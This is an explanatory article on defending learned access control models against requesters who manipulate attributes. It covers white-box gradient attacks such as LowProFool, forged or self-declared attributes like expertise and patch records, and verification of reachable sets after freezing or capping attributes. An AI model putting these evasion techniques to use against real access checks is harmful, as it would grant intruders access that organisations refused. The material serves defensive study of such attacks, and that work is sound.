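# Defending Learned Access Control Systems Against Manipulated Attributes

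## How a learned access control system decides and what a requester can change

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides who may do what with which resource, such as who may open a payroll file or restart a pump. In most organisations, people write the rules for these decisions. A learned access control system replaces the rules with a model trained on past decisions. The model takes in attributes, which are recorded facts about the user, the resource and the situation, and grants or refuses access based on the combinations it learned from those decisions. A requester (the person or program asking for access) who can alter the right attribute may turn a refusal into a grant. False attributes defeat written rules too, but anyone can see which attributes matter to a rule by reading it, whereas a trained model has no such list to read.

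### From request to decision

*Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one such design. A user, Alice, asks to perform an operation, op2, on a resource, projectA, and her request contains only those three items. A program called the decision engine receives the request and looks up the attributes of Alice and projectA in the organisation's internal databases. Each attribute value is a category with an integer code, which the engine converts to a row of zeros with a single one at the category's position (one-hot encoding). A neural network takes these rows and returns, for each of four possible operations, a probability that granting access is correct. In this example, the probability for op2 is above the threshold, which was 0.5 in all the experiments, so the engine grants the request.

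Alice cannot type in a department or a job title at any point in this sequence. The network takes its inputs from the databases, unlike an image classifier, which receives whatever picture someone submits. To cheat, Alice has to change a record before the network reads it, or change the thing the record describes.

The network learns from authorization tuples, each of which combines a user's attributes, a resource's attributes and the correct access decision. One tuple in the study lists user number 1011, resource number 2021, eight values for the user and eight for the resource. It ends with the digits 1 1 0 1, which mean that the user may perform the first, second and fourth operations on the resource but not the third. Nobi and colleagues call the user and resource values metadata, because they come from the ordinary running of email, personnel and storage systems, and reserve the word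 "attribute" for facts that an administrator has prepared for access decisions. A join date and a spending history are metadata in this sense, while a customer status of "platinum" that someone worked out from them is an attribute. Both are attributes in the wider sense of any recorded fact that the model reads. The difference still matters for security because a fact that was not recorded for access decisions may not be protected from editing.

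The established approach closest to this one is attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which an administrator writes rules over the same sort of facts. *Machine Learning in Access Control: A Taxonomy and Survey* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a department that opens a resource only to users whose job role is "sales_manager". Another rule might let students read documents that belong to their own department. A computer science student could then read a computer science document regardless of when the student joined, because the rule does not mention join dates.

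With a neural network, every input attribute can raise or lower the probability. Nobi and colleagues ranked attributes by influence using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. One user in their data, Carol, was not allowed to perform an operation on a resource. When they replaced two of Carol's attributes with those of Dave, who was allowed to perform that operation on another resource, the network granted Carol's request. They then took all 4,581 tuples for which that operation was refused and replaced attributes with values from a single granted tuple, one after another, starting with the most influential. Changing one attribute turned about 5% of the refusals into grants, and changing two turned about a third. Further changes raised the share above half, but the sixth lowered it to below 40%.

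They offered this as a tool for administrators to estimate the effect of a change, but an attacker could use it the same way. However, the attributes were synthetic numbers with no meaning, and the most influential of them described the resource, not the user. The figures therefore measure how readily the network responds to altered records, not whether a real requester could alter them.

### Why organisations try models, and how far they have got

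Access rules take a lot of work to write and maintain. Administrators have to design suitable attributes, write rules that use them, and update both as people change jobs and new applications arrive. Some users end up with access they should not have, because granting access too broadly saves administrators work, and others lack access they need. According to the 2022 survey, cloud systems and networks of connected devices have too many users and resources for anyone to list every rule. Conditions can also change by the minute. *Environment Aware Deep Learning Based Access Control Model* (Chhetri, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) describes an oil factory in which a gas leak should immediately shut workers out of the gas chamber and the pumps.

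Software can extract rules from existing permissions, but these rules tend to work poorly for users and resources absent from those permissions. On the test data of Nobi and colleagues, a rule miner called Rhapsody granted between 20% and 85% of the requests it should have granted, and an older algorithm by Xu and Stoller granted at most 25%. Both rarely granted requests they should have refused. On most of the synthetic data sets, the neural networks granted over 95% of the requests they should have granted and fewer than 5% of the others. They had no apparent advantage on two real data sets from Amazon. In one of these, 93% of the records were grants, and the networks became biased towards granting.

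Models that make access decisions on their own remain a research subject. In *Machine Learning in Access Control: A Taxonomy*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between systems in which a model helps people write or check rules and systems in which the model decides, and they describe the field as "still in its infancy". They list twelve works on using models to make access decisions and on administering those decisions. Five used real-world data, all drawn from the employee records that Amazon released in 2011 and 2013.

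Work from 2026 has moved on to language models but is not much closer to daily use. In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Hasan (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small language model, on synthetic records from a system in which students submit and review homework. The model decided 98.5% of the cases correctly, against 58.5% for their ABAC baseline. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a program had computed the correct answers from seven written policies, and applying those policies in full would have scored 100%.

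Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, published in October, hand the decision to a group of language-model agents. They start from zero trust, the principle that a system checks every request afresh, even one from inside its own network. A gateway intercepts the request, adds facts about the session, the device and its certificate, and passes everything on. Agents for identity, certificates and known threats look at it first, and a refusal from any of them is final. If they all agree to a grant, further agents examine such things as the state of the device and the user's permissions. Each agent returns a trust score s and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1, and the system computes a weighted mean:

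T = (c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + … + cₙ)

It grants the request if T reaches the threshold of the resource's zone, for instance 0.70 where sensitivity is low and 0.85 where it is high. In the worked example, a drone requests write access to a shared data store with a threshold of 0.85. Four agents with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95 all return a score of 1, so T is 1 and the drone may write. If the device health agent, whose confidence is 0.70, had instead found missing patches and returned 0.2, T would have been 2.74/3.30, or 0.83, and the request would have failed. A forged patch record that raised this score to 0.5 would have brought T to 0.89, and the request would have succeeded.

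On 160 synthetic requests, the agents made eight mistakes, three of which granted requests that should have been denied. A program that used if-then rules to apply the same policies made no mistakes and took 0.7 milliseconds per request. The agents took between 45 and 134 seconds per request in the traces that Roy and colleagues timed, on hardware without a graphics processor. They accept that the prototype cannot enforce access in real time, and they ran no attacks against it. They argue for agents largely on the basis of situations that no rule covers yet, but the test included no such situation, since the rule-based program decided all 160 requests correctly.

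In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (October 2026), Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati write that learned components increasingly take part in access decisions. They too had to use published policies, because organisations rarely release their real policies and logs. None of these three studies reports a model deciding live requests in an organisation.

### Errors, and attackers who cause them

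A false permit grants a request that the system should refuse, and a false denial refuses one that it should grant. False permits can be more harmful, according to the 2025 taxonomy, and they are the error an attacker wants.

False permits and false denials both occur without any attacker. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati trained a model on E-Document, a public policy for exchanging business documents, and found that it granted 30.3% of the requests that the policy refuses and refused 5.8% of those that it grants. The simplest remedy is to require more certainty before granting a request, but when they added a statistical gate that held false permits to 1%, the system refused 69.5% of legitimate requests on E-Document and 22.1% on a second policy, for managing a workforce. The gate also doesn't defend against manipulation, because its guarantee no longer holds once someone corrupts the inputs.

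In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, without altering the model, so that it wrongly gives the decision the attacker wants. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem. Evasion is usually measured by its success rate, the share of attempted inputs that produce the decision the attacker wants.

Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which attribute to change, much as Nobi and colleagues did for Carol. A black-box attacker can only submit requests and see the answers. This is slow inside an organisation, because each probe is an access request under somebody's name, and trying a new combination of attributes means first getting the altered values into the records. An adaptive attacker, who may be white-box or black-box, knows which defence is in place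 and designs the attack around it. For example, if the organisation has locked its job titles, the attacker will turn to an attribute it has not locked.

Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues found only one study of attacks on learned access control, their own from 2022. In that study, restricting what the attacker could change made the attacks somewhat less effective.

### Who controls an attribute

The organisation sets a requester's job role, department, security clearance and date of joining, usually in a personnel system or identity server that ordinary employees cannot write to. To change one of these values, a requester would need a stolen administrator account, an accomplice in the personnel office or a real transfer to another job. Most resource attributes are just as hard to change, except on resources the requester created. Someone who creates a document can often choose its type or name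 its owner.

Expertise is different because users often declare it themselves. In one of the five public policies that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati examined, people may request a project task only if their expertise covers what the task requires. Where employees fill in their own skills profile, they can meet that condition with a minute's editing, whether a written rule or a trained model makes the decision.

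Login frequency, working hours and the record of what someone has opened before all depend on that person's behaviour. Among the designs in the 2025 taxonomy, one from 2006 learned from login times and one from 2020 took account of how often a user makes requests. A requester can change these attributes without falsifying anything. Someone who wants to look like a regular user of a system can log in every morning for two months. The log will be accurate, so protecting it against tampering does not prevent this. The attack does take time, and a colleague may wonder about the sudden interest.

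The last group of attributes comes from the device or the surroundings, and includes time of day, location, network address, firmware, patches and sensor readings. How easily a requester can change them depends partly on who owns the instrument that takes the measurement. In the factory that Chhetri and colleagues describe, temperature, gas and weather readings feed into a threat level of 0 or 1, and at level 1 most workers lose access to the boiler room and the pumps. A worker who wanted that access back would have to tamper with the factory's own sensors. A laptop that reports its own patch status is much easier to manipulate, because the person requesting access may control it completely.

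How easily a requester can fake an attribute depends on what records it, not just on its name. Location is hard to fake if a badge reader at the door records it, and easy if the requester's phone does. In their threat model, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati assume that an attacker can alter every attribute that no trusted source vouches for. They also surround the learned model with fixed deny rules.

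### Whether a change is possible, and what it costs

Much of the thinking about evasion attacks comes from work on images, where the attacker changes many pixels, each by an amount too small for a person to see. Researchers cap the size of the change the attacker can make, because a visibly altered image would reveal the attack.

Access records leave little room for small changes. In one-hot encoding, moving a requester from one department to another changes exactly two positions, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Every pair of departments is therefore equally far apart, however different their work. A network can process a value that is nine tenths sales and one tenth accounts, but a personnel database cannot store it. The change does not have to be invisible when the engine decides, because nobody is looking at the record then. An auditor may find it later, which is one of the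 risks the attacker has to consider.

Nobi and colleagues argued in 2022 that some attributes are more trustworthy than others, so an attacker cannot freely alter a whole record, and that defenders could use this limit. They also asked whether a system would cope with attribute hiding, in which the requester gains access by withholding a value instead of falsifying it, but did not answer the question.

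In access control, the size of a change matters less than whether the requester can make it, and how much money, time and risk of discovery it would involve. Suppose an engine grants a request when the model's probability exceeds 0.5, and the model gives one request a probability of 0.30. A new job role would raise this to 0.90, but the requester cannot get one. A false claim of expertise would raise it only to 0.45. Combining that claim with two months of daily logins would raise it to 0.55, and the engine would grant the request. A defender who protected only the most influential attribute, the job role, would not prevent this.

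## An experiment in making influential attributes harder to change

In 2022, Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu ran the first experiment on how much harder it becomes to deceive a learned access control system when some attributes are harder to change than others. When every attribute was equally easy to change, their white-box attack succeeded on more than 95% of the inputs they tried. When the influential attributes were the most heavily restricted, it still succeeded on 75% to 79%. They reported the experiment in a paper for a data science conference in Milan. *Towards Machine Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi's dissertation (2022), gives a longer account.

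In the scenario Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu consider, a user who was denied access, or someone helping them, changes the stored attributes of the user and the resource and repeats the request. Some attributes are better protected than others, so the researchers gave each one an accessibility constraint, a weight from 0 to 1 that rises with the difficulty of changing the attribute.

### What the attacker minimises

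Let x be the list of numbers that the model receives about a user and a resource, and p the list of changes that the attacker makes to them. The model then receives x + p. It gives one decision for x, and the attacker wants the opposite one, the target. Many different changes might achieve this, and the attacker looks for the p that makes the following sum as small as possible:

loss(x + p, target) + ω‖p‖

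The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the target. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu used binary cross-entropy. For an attacker who wants a grant, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a grant, so the loss is 2.30 at a probability of 0.10 and 0.11 at 0.90. The term ‖p‖ is the size of the whole change, usually measured by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The weight ω is a positive number fixed in advance. The larger it is, the more the attacker avoids big changes, even if that means missing the target.

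The second version adds the accessibility constraint:

loss(x + p, target) + ω‖p∘c‖

Here c is the list of weights, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. Each change is multiplied by its attribute's weight before it counts towards the total size.

Suppose job role has a weight of 0.9, expertise has a weight of 0.1, and ω is 6, the value used for the smaller of the two systems in the experiment. Moving the job role input by 0.5 adds 6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.7 to the sum, while the same change to expertise adds 0.3. An attacker who minimises this sum will not change the job role unless doing so lowers the loss by at least 2.4 more than changing expertise would. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu expected such weights to make successful alterations harder to find.

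### How the attack searches

Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu adapted their search procedure, LowProFool, from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), in which Ballet and colleagues studied financial records. Ballet and colleagues assumed that a person checking a record looks hardest at the most important attributes, so they gave those attributes high weights, which penalized changes to them and let the attack make larger changes elsewhere. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, still classes LowProFool as a method for altering unimportant attributes so that people do not notice. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu kept the arithmetic but used a high weight to represent the difficulty of changing an attribute rather than the risk of the change being discovered.

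In its adapted form, the search runs as follows:

1. Set every entry of p to zero, so that the record starts unaltered.
2. Calculate the gradient of the sum, which gives, for each input, how fast the sum would rise or fall if that input moved slightly. This step requires the model's internals.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step factor, α, and change p by the result. Inputs that do most to reduce the loss move furthest. The penalty pulls altered inputs back towards their original values, and pulls hardest on those with high weights.
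4. Add p to the original record and cut off anything outside the range from 0 to 1, so that 1.3 becomes 1 and −0.2 becomes 0.
5. Give the altered record to the model and note whether the decision has changed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds. Of all the altered records that changed the decision, keep the one with the smallest weighted change. If there are none, the attempt has failed.

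The direction of the search in step 3 is unclear. Nobi writes that the search moves up the gradient when the target is a grant and down it when the target is a refusal. That would be right for the gradient of the grant probability, but the sum defined above gets smaller as the attacker approaches either target, so a search that minimises it should always move down.

### Two simulated systems

Both systems came from synthetic data that Nobi and colleagues had generated for their earlier study of access decisions. A program generated attributes and random rules over them. For each rule, it created users who satisfied the rule and resources that at least one of those users could access. The rules determined the authorization tuples. Each system had about 5,000 users and 5,000 resources. The first had about 12,000 tuples, with eight user attributes and eight resource attributes. The second had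 about 19,000 tuples, with ten of each.

The model was a ResNet, a deep neural network originally designed for images. It had 8 layers for the first system and 50 for the second. The data covered four operations, but the attack experiment used only one, so the model made one decision for each pair of user and resource.

Real organisations' data includes both quantities, such as age or salary, and categories, such as job title. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu knew of no public access control data that contained both. Three years later, the 2025 taxonomy *Machine Learning in Access Control* still listed the shortage of public real-world data among the field's limitations. Their own data contained only coded categories, so to imitate a mixture they treated the first half of the user attributes and the first half of the resource attributes as continuous. They rescaled the codes of these attributes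 to run from 0 to 1 and one-hot encoded the rest.

This gives half of the attributes an order that corresponds to nothing in an organisation. Category 31 is no closer in meaning to category 30 than category 90 is, but after rescaling it is much closer in number. An attack that moves in small steps can exploit this order.

The weights had a similar weakness. For each attribute, Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu calculated Pearson's correlation with the decision, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and used its absolute value as the accessibility constraint. They reasoned that administrators would probably protect the most influential attributes most strongly. They chose correlation over integrated gradients, their own method for ranking attributes by influence, because they judged that correlation better imitates human intuition.

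Correlation is a poor measure of a categorical attribute's influence, because it depends on how the categories are numbered. Suppose three departments of equal size have codes 1, 2 and 3, and only members of department 2 may open a file. The department alone determines the decision, yet its correlation with the decision is zero, because access rises and then falls as the code increases. If an administrator swaps the codes of the second and third departments, the correlation becomes 0.87. In this experiment, an attacker could change departments without penalty under the first numbering, but the department would be one of the hardest attributes to change under the second.

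Even a perfect measure of influence would not show how hard an attribute is to change, since self-declared expertise, for example, can be both influential and easy to edit. Because Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu tied the weights to influence, they tested a favourable case in which an organisation has already protected the attributes the model is most sensitive to. They did not compare these weights with weights assigned another way, such as at random, so the results do not show how much the choice of which attributes to protect contributed.

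### How far the success rate fell

They ran the attack with and without the accessibility constraint on several subsets of different sizes from each system's records and averaged the success rates.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization tuples | about 12,000 | about 19,000 |
| Attributes | 16 | 20 |
| ResNet layers | 8 | 50 |
| Step factor α | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Penalty weight ω | 6 | 5.7 |
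| Success rate without the constraint | above 95% | above 98% |
| Success rate with the constraint | 75% on average | 79% on average |

Nobi calls this "a dramatic reduction" and takes it as confirmation of the hypothesis. In the first system, the share of attempts that failed rose from under 5% to about 25%, a large relative change. But about 75% still succeeded, which matters more to an organisation protecting its files. An attacker often wants more than one file or has more than one account. If failures were independent, two attempts at a 75% success rate would produce at least one grant 94% of the time.

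The success rate counts every changed decision, whether the attack turns a refusal into a grant or a grant into a refusal. Nobi does not give the proportion of each. A defender would want the two rates separately, because someone who locks a colleague out of a file has caused trouble but has not gained access.

Elsewhere, Nobi's conclusions are more cautious. In the dissertation's abstract, Nobi claims only that such constraints could reduce attacks "to some extent", and at the end of the chapter on the experiment, Nobi warns that the constraint may not be enough in some cases. In the slides for the dissertation defence, Nobi adds that a system without such restrictions needs a better defence. The experiment did not include adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked examples, although *Machine Learning in Access Control*, the survey that Nobi and others published in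 the same year, had named it as one of the most successful defences in other fields.

### A price that the attacker can decline to pay

The accessibility constraint is only a penalty in the attacker's objective. The attack avoids changing a job role because of that penalty, but nothing in the simulated systems prevents the change. An attacker who cares only about opening the file can set ω to zero, which removes the penalty from both formulas and leaves the weights with no effect. A hard limit would rule out the change whatever the value of ω.

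A penalty can also steer the search away from changes that a real intruder would gladly make. Suppose the model gives a request a grant probability of 0.10, and a transfer to another department would raise it to 0.90. In one-hot encoding, the transfer changes two inputs by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If both inputs have a weight of 0.5 and ω is 6, the penalty is 4.24. The transfer would raise the attacker's sum from 2.30 to 0.11 + 4.24 = 4.35, so the search is penalized for a change that would get the intruder the file. LowProFool keeps any altered record that changes the decision, even if the sum is high, but the penalty may pull the search back before it reaches one. A drop in the success rate of a weighted attack is therefore weak evidence that the system has become safer.

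The two formulas also don't explain the size of the drop. Every weight in c lies between 0 and 1, so ‖p∘c‖ is never larger than ‖p‖. If ω stays the same, the accessibility constraint therefore never increases the penalty for an alteration. In the earlier example, the penalty for changing the job role by 0.5 is 2.7 with the weight and 3.0 without it, while for expertise the weight reduces the penalty from 3.0 to 0.3. Any alteration that lowered the attacker's sum without the weights still lowers it with them.

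Something else must have made the constrained attack less successful. Nobi gives only one value of ω for each system and describes it as the weight that discourages changes to restricted attributes, so the unconstrained attack may have run with a smaller ω, or with none. In that case, the experiment compared an attack that faced little or no penalty for large changes with one that faced a heavy penalty, and much of the drop may have had nothing to do with which attributes carried the high weights. Alternatively, the weights may have directed the search towards attributes with little influence, so that it used up its rounds before it succeeded. An attacker could then recover some of the lost successes by letting the search run longer.

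The settings may matter as much as the weights. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu chose α and ω by trial and error, and Nobi acknowledges that the attack's performance depends strongly on them. If the size of the change is Euclidean, the penalty in the unconstrained formula adds a movement of length α × ω to every round. With the published values, that is 1.2 in the first system and 4.0 in the second, although no single input can move by more than 1. Steps this long can carry the search past an alteration that would have worked. Nobi reports only one setting per system. Runs with ω rising from zero would have shown how the success rate depends on ω.

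Real attacks take effort, and a defender would want to know how much effort each successful attack required and which attributes it altered, but Nobi reports neither. Some successful attacks may have made small changes to many weakly protected attributes, while others may have changed the most protected attribute and incurred the penalty. An organisation would respond to these differently, but both count equally towards the 75%.

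The experiment also used only one attack, LowProFool. A white-box test gives the attacker every advantage, so it is a hard test of a defence, but only if the attack is a good one. A weak attack makes any defence look better. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared LowProFool with four other attacks, on ordinary tabular data instead of access control records. Two of these, DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, made changes that were harder to notice overall. A stronger attack might have found successful alterations where LowProFool failed, under the same weights. Nobi left black-box attackers to later research, and a study of them followed in 2026.

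### Altered records that may not exist

Ballet and colleagues built LowProFool for continuous attributes. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu also applied it to categories, which the search can then move by a fraction. Nobi lists their changes to the algorithm: the new objective with its weights, the loss, the rule for the search direction, and the cut-off in step 4, which keeps each input between 0 and 1. None of these changes turns the altered inputs back into a single valid category before the attempt counts as a success.

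Suppose the model has one input for each of three departments (accounts, sales and payroll), and the user works in accounts. The original inputs are 1, 0 and 0. After several rounds, the search arrives at 0.8, 0 and 0.45, and the model grants the request with a probability of 0.55. Every input lies within the permitted range, so the attempt counts as a success, but the inputs don't correspond to any real department. The nearest one is accounts, the user's original department, for which the model refuses the request.

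The same problem affects the attributes that the experiment treated as continuous. If an attribute's codes run from 0 to 100, rescaling turns the code 30 into 0.30. An attack that moves this value to 0.304 produces category 30.4, which doesn't exist.

A fractional change is also smaller than a real one. In the example, its Euclidean size is 0.49, about a third of the 1.41 needed for a complete move to another department. A search that minimises the size of the change therefore tends to produce such records, and a penalty on size strengthens this tendency. By 2022 other researchers had begun to work on this problem. Nobi cites a framework by Mathov and colleagues that converts mixed records into a continuous form and then keeps the altered versions consistent with the distribution of the real data.

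If the program behind the experiment does not restore valid categories either, the success rates describe how the network responds to arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1. Some of the successes would disappear if the altered records had to be entered in a database, so the rates of 95% and 75% could both be too high. They could also be too low. For example, changing the department to payroll might have given a grant probability of 0.97, but a search that takes small steps under a heavy penalty might never have tried it. An attack that tried each real department in turn would have found it.

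## What freezing attributes and capping their values guarantees

In Nobi's experiment, the accessibility constraint made some changes harder for the attacker but ruled none of them out. A frozen attribute is one the requester cannot change. A value cap limits the values a requester can reach without independent proof, such as a certificate that the organisation checks. Both restrictions reduce the set of inputs an attacker can reach, and a defender can then check every input that remains. If the model would deny access for all of them, an attacker who cannot break the restrictions cannot gain access, even with knowledge of the model's internals.

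### The reachable set

The reachable set of a requester contains all the inputs that this requester could present under the restrictions in force. Let x be the requester's present record, R(x) the reachable set, s(z) the model's score for an input z, and t the threshold for a grant. A denial is safe if the highest score over the reachable set stays below the threshold:

max s(z) < t, where z ranges over R(x)

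Unlike a success rate, which measures only the attacks that somebody tried, this condition covers every attack within the reachable set that the defender wrote down. It applies to only one model and one resource. If employees can edit a supposedly frozen job title through a forgotten web form, the calculation may be correct, but it uses the wrong set.

The term comes from work on loans. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) looked for applicants whom a model refuses whatever they do. Such refusals are a defect in lending, because they shut people out of credit, but they are what the defender wants in access control. The lending results in this section therefore have the opposite meaning for security, since an applicant who can act to get a loan corresponds to an attacker who can overturn a denial. Kothari and colleagues point out that the same check can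 reveal whether users can manipulate a content filter.

A reachable set can also account for attributes that can only increase and for changes that bring others with them, as when two more years of account history also make the customer two years older. In Kothari and colleagues' smallest example, a model uses two facts: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but not back. A person with two noes has four reachable records, while a person with two yeses has only their present one. The most accurate model for that data refuses only people with two yeses, so all 42 people it refuses have no way to get approved, including 15 who would have repaid the loan.

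### A worked example

Suppose a model computes

score = −2 + 3·role + 1.5·expertise + 1·login activity

with each attribute scaled from 0 to 1, and the engine grants access if the score is above 0. A requester has a role value of 0, expertise of 0.2 and login activity of 0.1. The score is −2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −1.6, so the engine refuses.

With no restrictions, the requester needs to change only one attribute. Raising role to 0.54 adds 1.62 and brings the score to +0.02, which is enough to get access. Role has the largest weight, so the defender freezes it. The requester can still claim full expertise and log in as often as possible, which gives a score of −2 + 1.5 + 1 = +0.5, again enough to get access.

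Neither change would have worked alone, because full expertise with the original login activity gives −0.4, and full login activity with the original expertise gives −0.7. Judging a restriction therefore requires considering the whole model rather than one attribute at a time.

If the defender also caps expertise at 0.5, the highest score falls to −2 + 0.75 + 1 = −0.25, and the denial is safe.

| Restrictions | Highest-scoring input (role, expertise, login activity) | Score | Decision |
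|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | +3.5 | grant |
| Expertise capped at 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 1 | +2.75 | grant |
| Role frozen at 0 | 0, 1, 1 | +0.5 | grant |
| Role frozen at 0, expertise capped at 0.66 | 0, 0.66, 1 | −0.01 | denial |
| Role frozen at 0, expertise capped at 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.25 | denial |

The cap can also cause legitimate users to be denied access. A user with a role of 0.3, expertise of 0.9 and login activity of 0.2 scores +0.45 without the cap. With it, the engine counts the expertise as 0.5, and the score drops to −0.15, so the user is wrongly denied. Independent proof of the expertise would restore access after some delay. With a cap of 0.66, the expert would score +0.09 and the first requester would still fail, but by a margin of only 0.01.

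The guarantee also depends on the value at which the role is frozen. Under the stricter cap of 0.5, an impostor who has the expert's role of 0.3 but no real expertise can reach −2 + 0.9 + 0.75 + 1 = +0.65. The stricter cap makes denials safe only for roles below about 0.08. For people in the expert's role, the system with this cap denies an honest user and still admits a determined impostor.

These caps have the practical advantage of being the same for everyone, so all requesters with the same frozen values and no extra proof share one reachable set. The result of −0.25 therefore holds for every such requester with a role of 0, whatever expertise they claim, including those who join later.

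Caps only roughly describe what a requester can achieve, though. Suppose the first requester has the time to raise expertise and login activity by a total of 0.9. Their best option is to raise expertise by 0.8 and login activity by 0.1, which gives a score of −0.3, a denial. Yet the requester could raise either attribute to its maximum on its own, so caps that allow for both possibilities also allow the combination that scores +0.5. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) prove in *CERBO* that, with two or more attributes, no set of separate caps matches a shared budget of effort. The caps either allow some combinations that exceed the budget or exclude some that fall within it. A defender could base the reachable set on the budget instead, but the guarantee would then fail against anyone willing to put in more effort.

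### How to find the highest score

In the worked example, the maximum is easy to find because the score is a weighted sum. The defender can set each attribute that the requester can change to whichever end of its range raises the score, regardless of the others. This shortcut fails when the effect of one attribute depends on another. A model might grant access to experts who log in rarely and refuse experts who log in constantly. Setting both attributes to 1 would then produce a denial, and the defender would miss the grant at an expertise of 1 and login activity of 0.2.

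When the attributes are categories with few values, a program can list every reachable record and run the model on each one. Kothari and colleagues do this, and it works for any model because it needs only the model's outputs. Three changeable attributes with ten, six and four possible values give 240 records, but eight attributes with ten values each give 100 million. To build the list faster, they divide the attributes into groups that can change independently, list the possibilities within each group and then combine them. If time runs out before the list is complete, their program can report a route it has found, but if it has found none, it must abstain rather than report that none exists.

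Enumeration also excludes the fractional categories that may have inflated Nobi's results, since the list contains only real departments and job titles. Enumeration covers continuous attributes only if the system rounds them to a limited number of values before passing them to the model.

Tree ensembles need a different method. A decision tree compares one attribute with a threshold at each branching point and ends in a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. All that matters is which side of each threshold a value falls on, so even continuous attributes divide into a finite number of regions, though there may be too many to list. The highest total can be found exactly with a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables represent the comparisons and leaves, and constraints keep the trees consistent with one another. The solver avoids checking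 every region by discarding large groups whose best possible total is too low.

A faster method computes an upper bound on the score by adding the highest reachable leaf value from each tree, without checking whether one record could reach all of those leaves. Suppose one tree gives +1 if expertise is above 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and another gives +1 if expertise is at most 0.4 and −1 otherwise. The bound is +2, but no record scores above 0. A bound below the threshold therefore proves that a denial is safe, but a bound above it does not prove that the denial is unsafe, because there may be no record that scores that high.

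*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the problem of checking whether a neural network's decision stays the same when some inputs, such as frozen attributes, are fixed and the rest take any possible values. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical tools bound the output by starting with the range of each input and computing the range of each neuron, layer by layer.

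These bounds can also be too wide. Suppose expertise e ranges from 0 to 0.5, login activity l ranges from 0 to 1, and two neurons compute max(0, 2e − l) and max(0, l − 2e). Each neuron can reach 1, so simple bounds put their sum at no more than 2. But the two are never active together, so the true maximum is 1. A tool can prove this by treating the cases 2e ≥ l and 2e < l separately. The best tools use branch and bound, which combines such splits with fast bounds, and they keep splitting until they find a proof or a successful attack, or run out of time.

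### Why a failed search proves nothing

A search for attacks tests only some of the reachable inputs. If it finds one that is granted access, the denial is unsafe, but finding none doesn't prove the denial safe, because an untested input may still be granted access.

Kothari and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested DiCE, a popular program that suggests changes to reverse a decision, on people whom a boosted tree model had refused credit. They then compared its answers with a complete enumeration of the possible changes. DiCE found nothing for 42.7% of those refused, and about half of the people in that group did have a route. For another 42.1% of those refused, it suggested impossible changes, which would be false alarms in a security test. DiCE missed no routes for the same type of model on a smaller German credit data set, so a good result on one data set is weak evidence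 of how it will do on another.

A search designed for a particular type of model does much better, but it still misses some routes. On tree ensembles that Hossain and colleagues had trained to leave people a way to reverse a refusal, an exact method found that 79% of refused people had an achievable route, and a specialised search found one for 77%. Roughly a tenth of the people for whom the search found no route could have reversed the decision.

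Gradient search does worse when someone has hidden the attack on purpose. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a test called SoundnessBench, which contains successful attacks that standard gradient search struggles to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a deliberately simple tool that relied on this kind of search found none of them, while the two strongest tools found 39 and 45. Many attacks on tabular models also use gradient search. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 13 of the 19 gradient-based attacks in the literature it reviews are adapted from attacks on images. If a defender runs several of them and all fail, they may be failing for the same reason.

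Testing a sample of people has a similar weakness. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested 100 random members from each of 20 groups of accounts under a linear model that detects automated Twitter accounts. In five groups, no sampled account could change the model's decision, but a proof covering every possible member confirmed this for only one of the five. An organisation that tests its present staff and finds that none can overturn a denial could wrongly assume the same of its next recruit.

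### What current tools can check

The timings below come from models that use credit, income or bail records and from neural networks with few inputs. These are the closest available comparison, but none of them are access control systems.

Exact checks of tree ensembles have become practical at moderate sizes. In 2019, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* described the mixed-integer method as accurate but very slow, and its slowest tests covered 50 records instead of 500. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues used an exact method on 35,009 refused people and 384 models. Their standard ensembles had 100 trees of depth 8, and the data had 13 to 23 inputs. A check took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person, and only one person's check reached the 20-second limit.

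However, these checks allowed each person only a small amount of effort, and a wide reachable set can be harder to search. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes finding an ensemble's highest output over all inputs as the most difficult verification task, because nothing narrows the possibilities. Freezing attributes therefore limits the attacker's options and also leaves the solver less to search.

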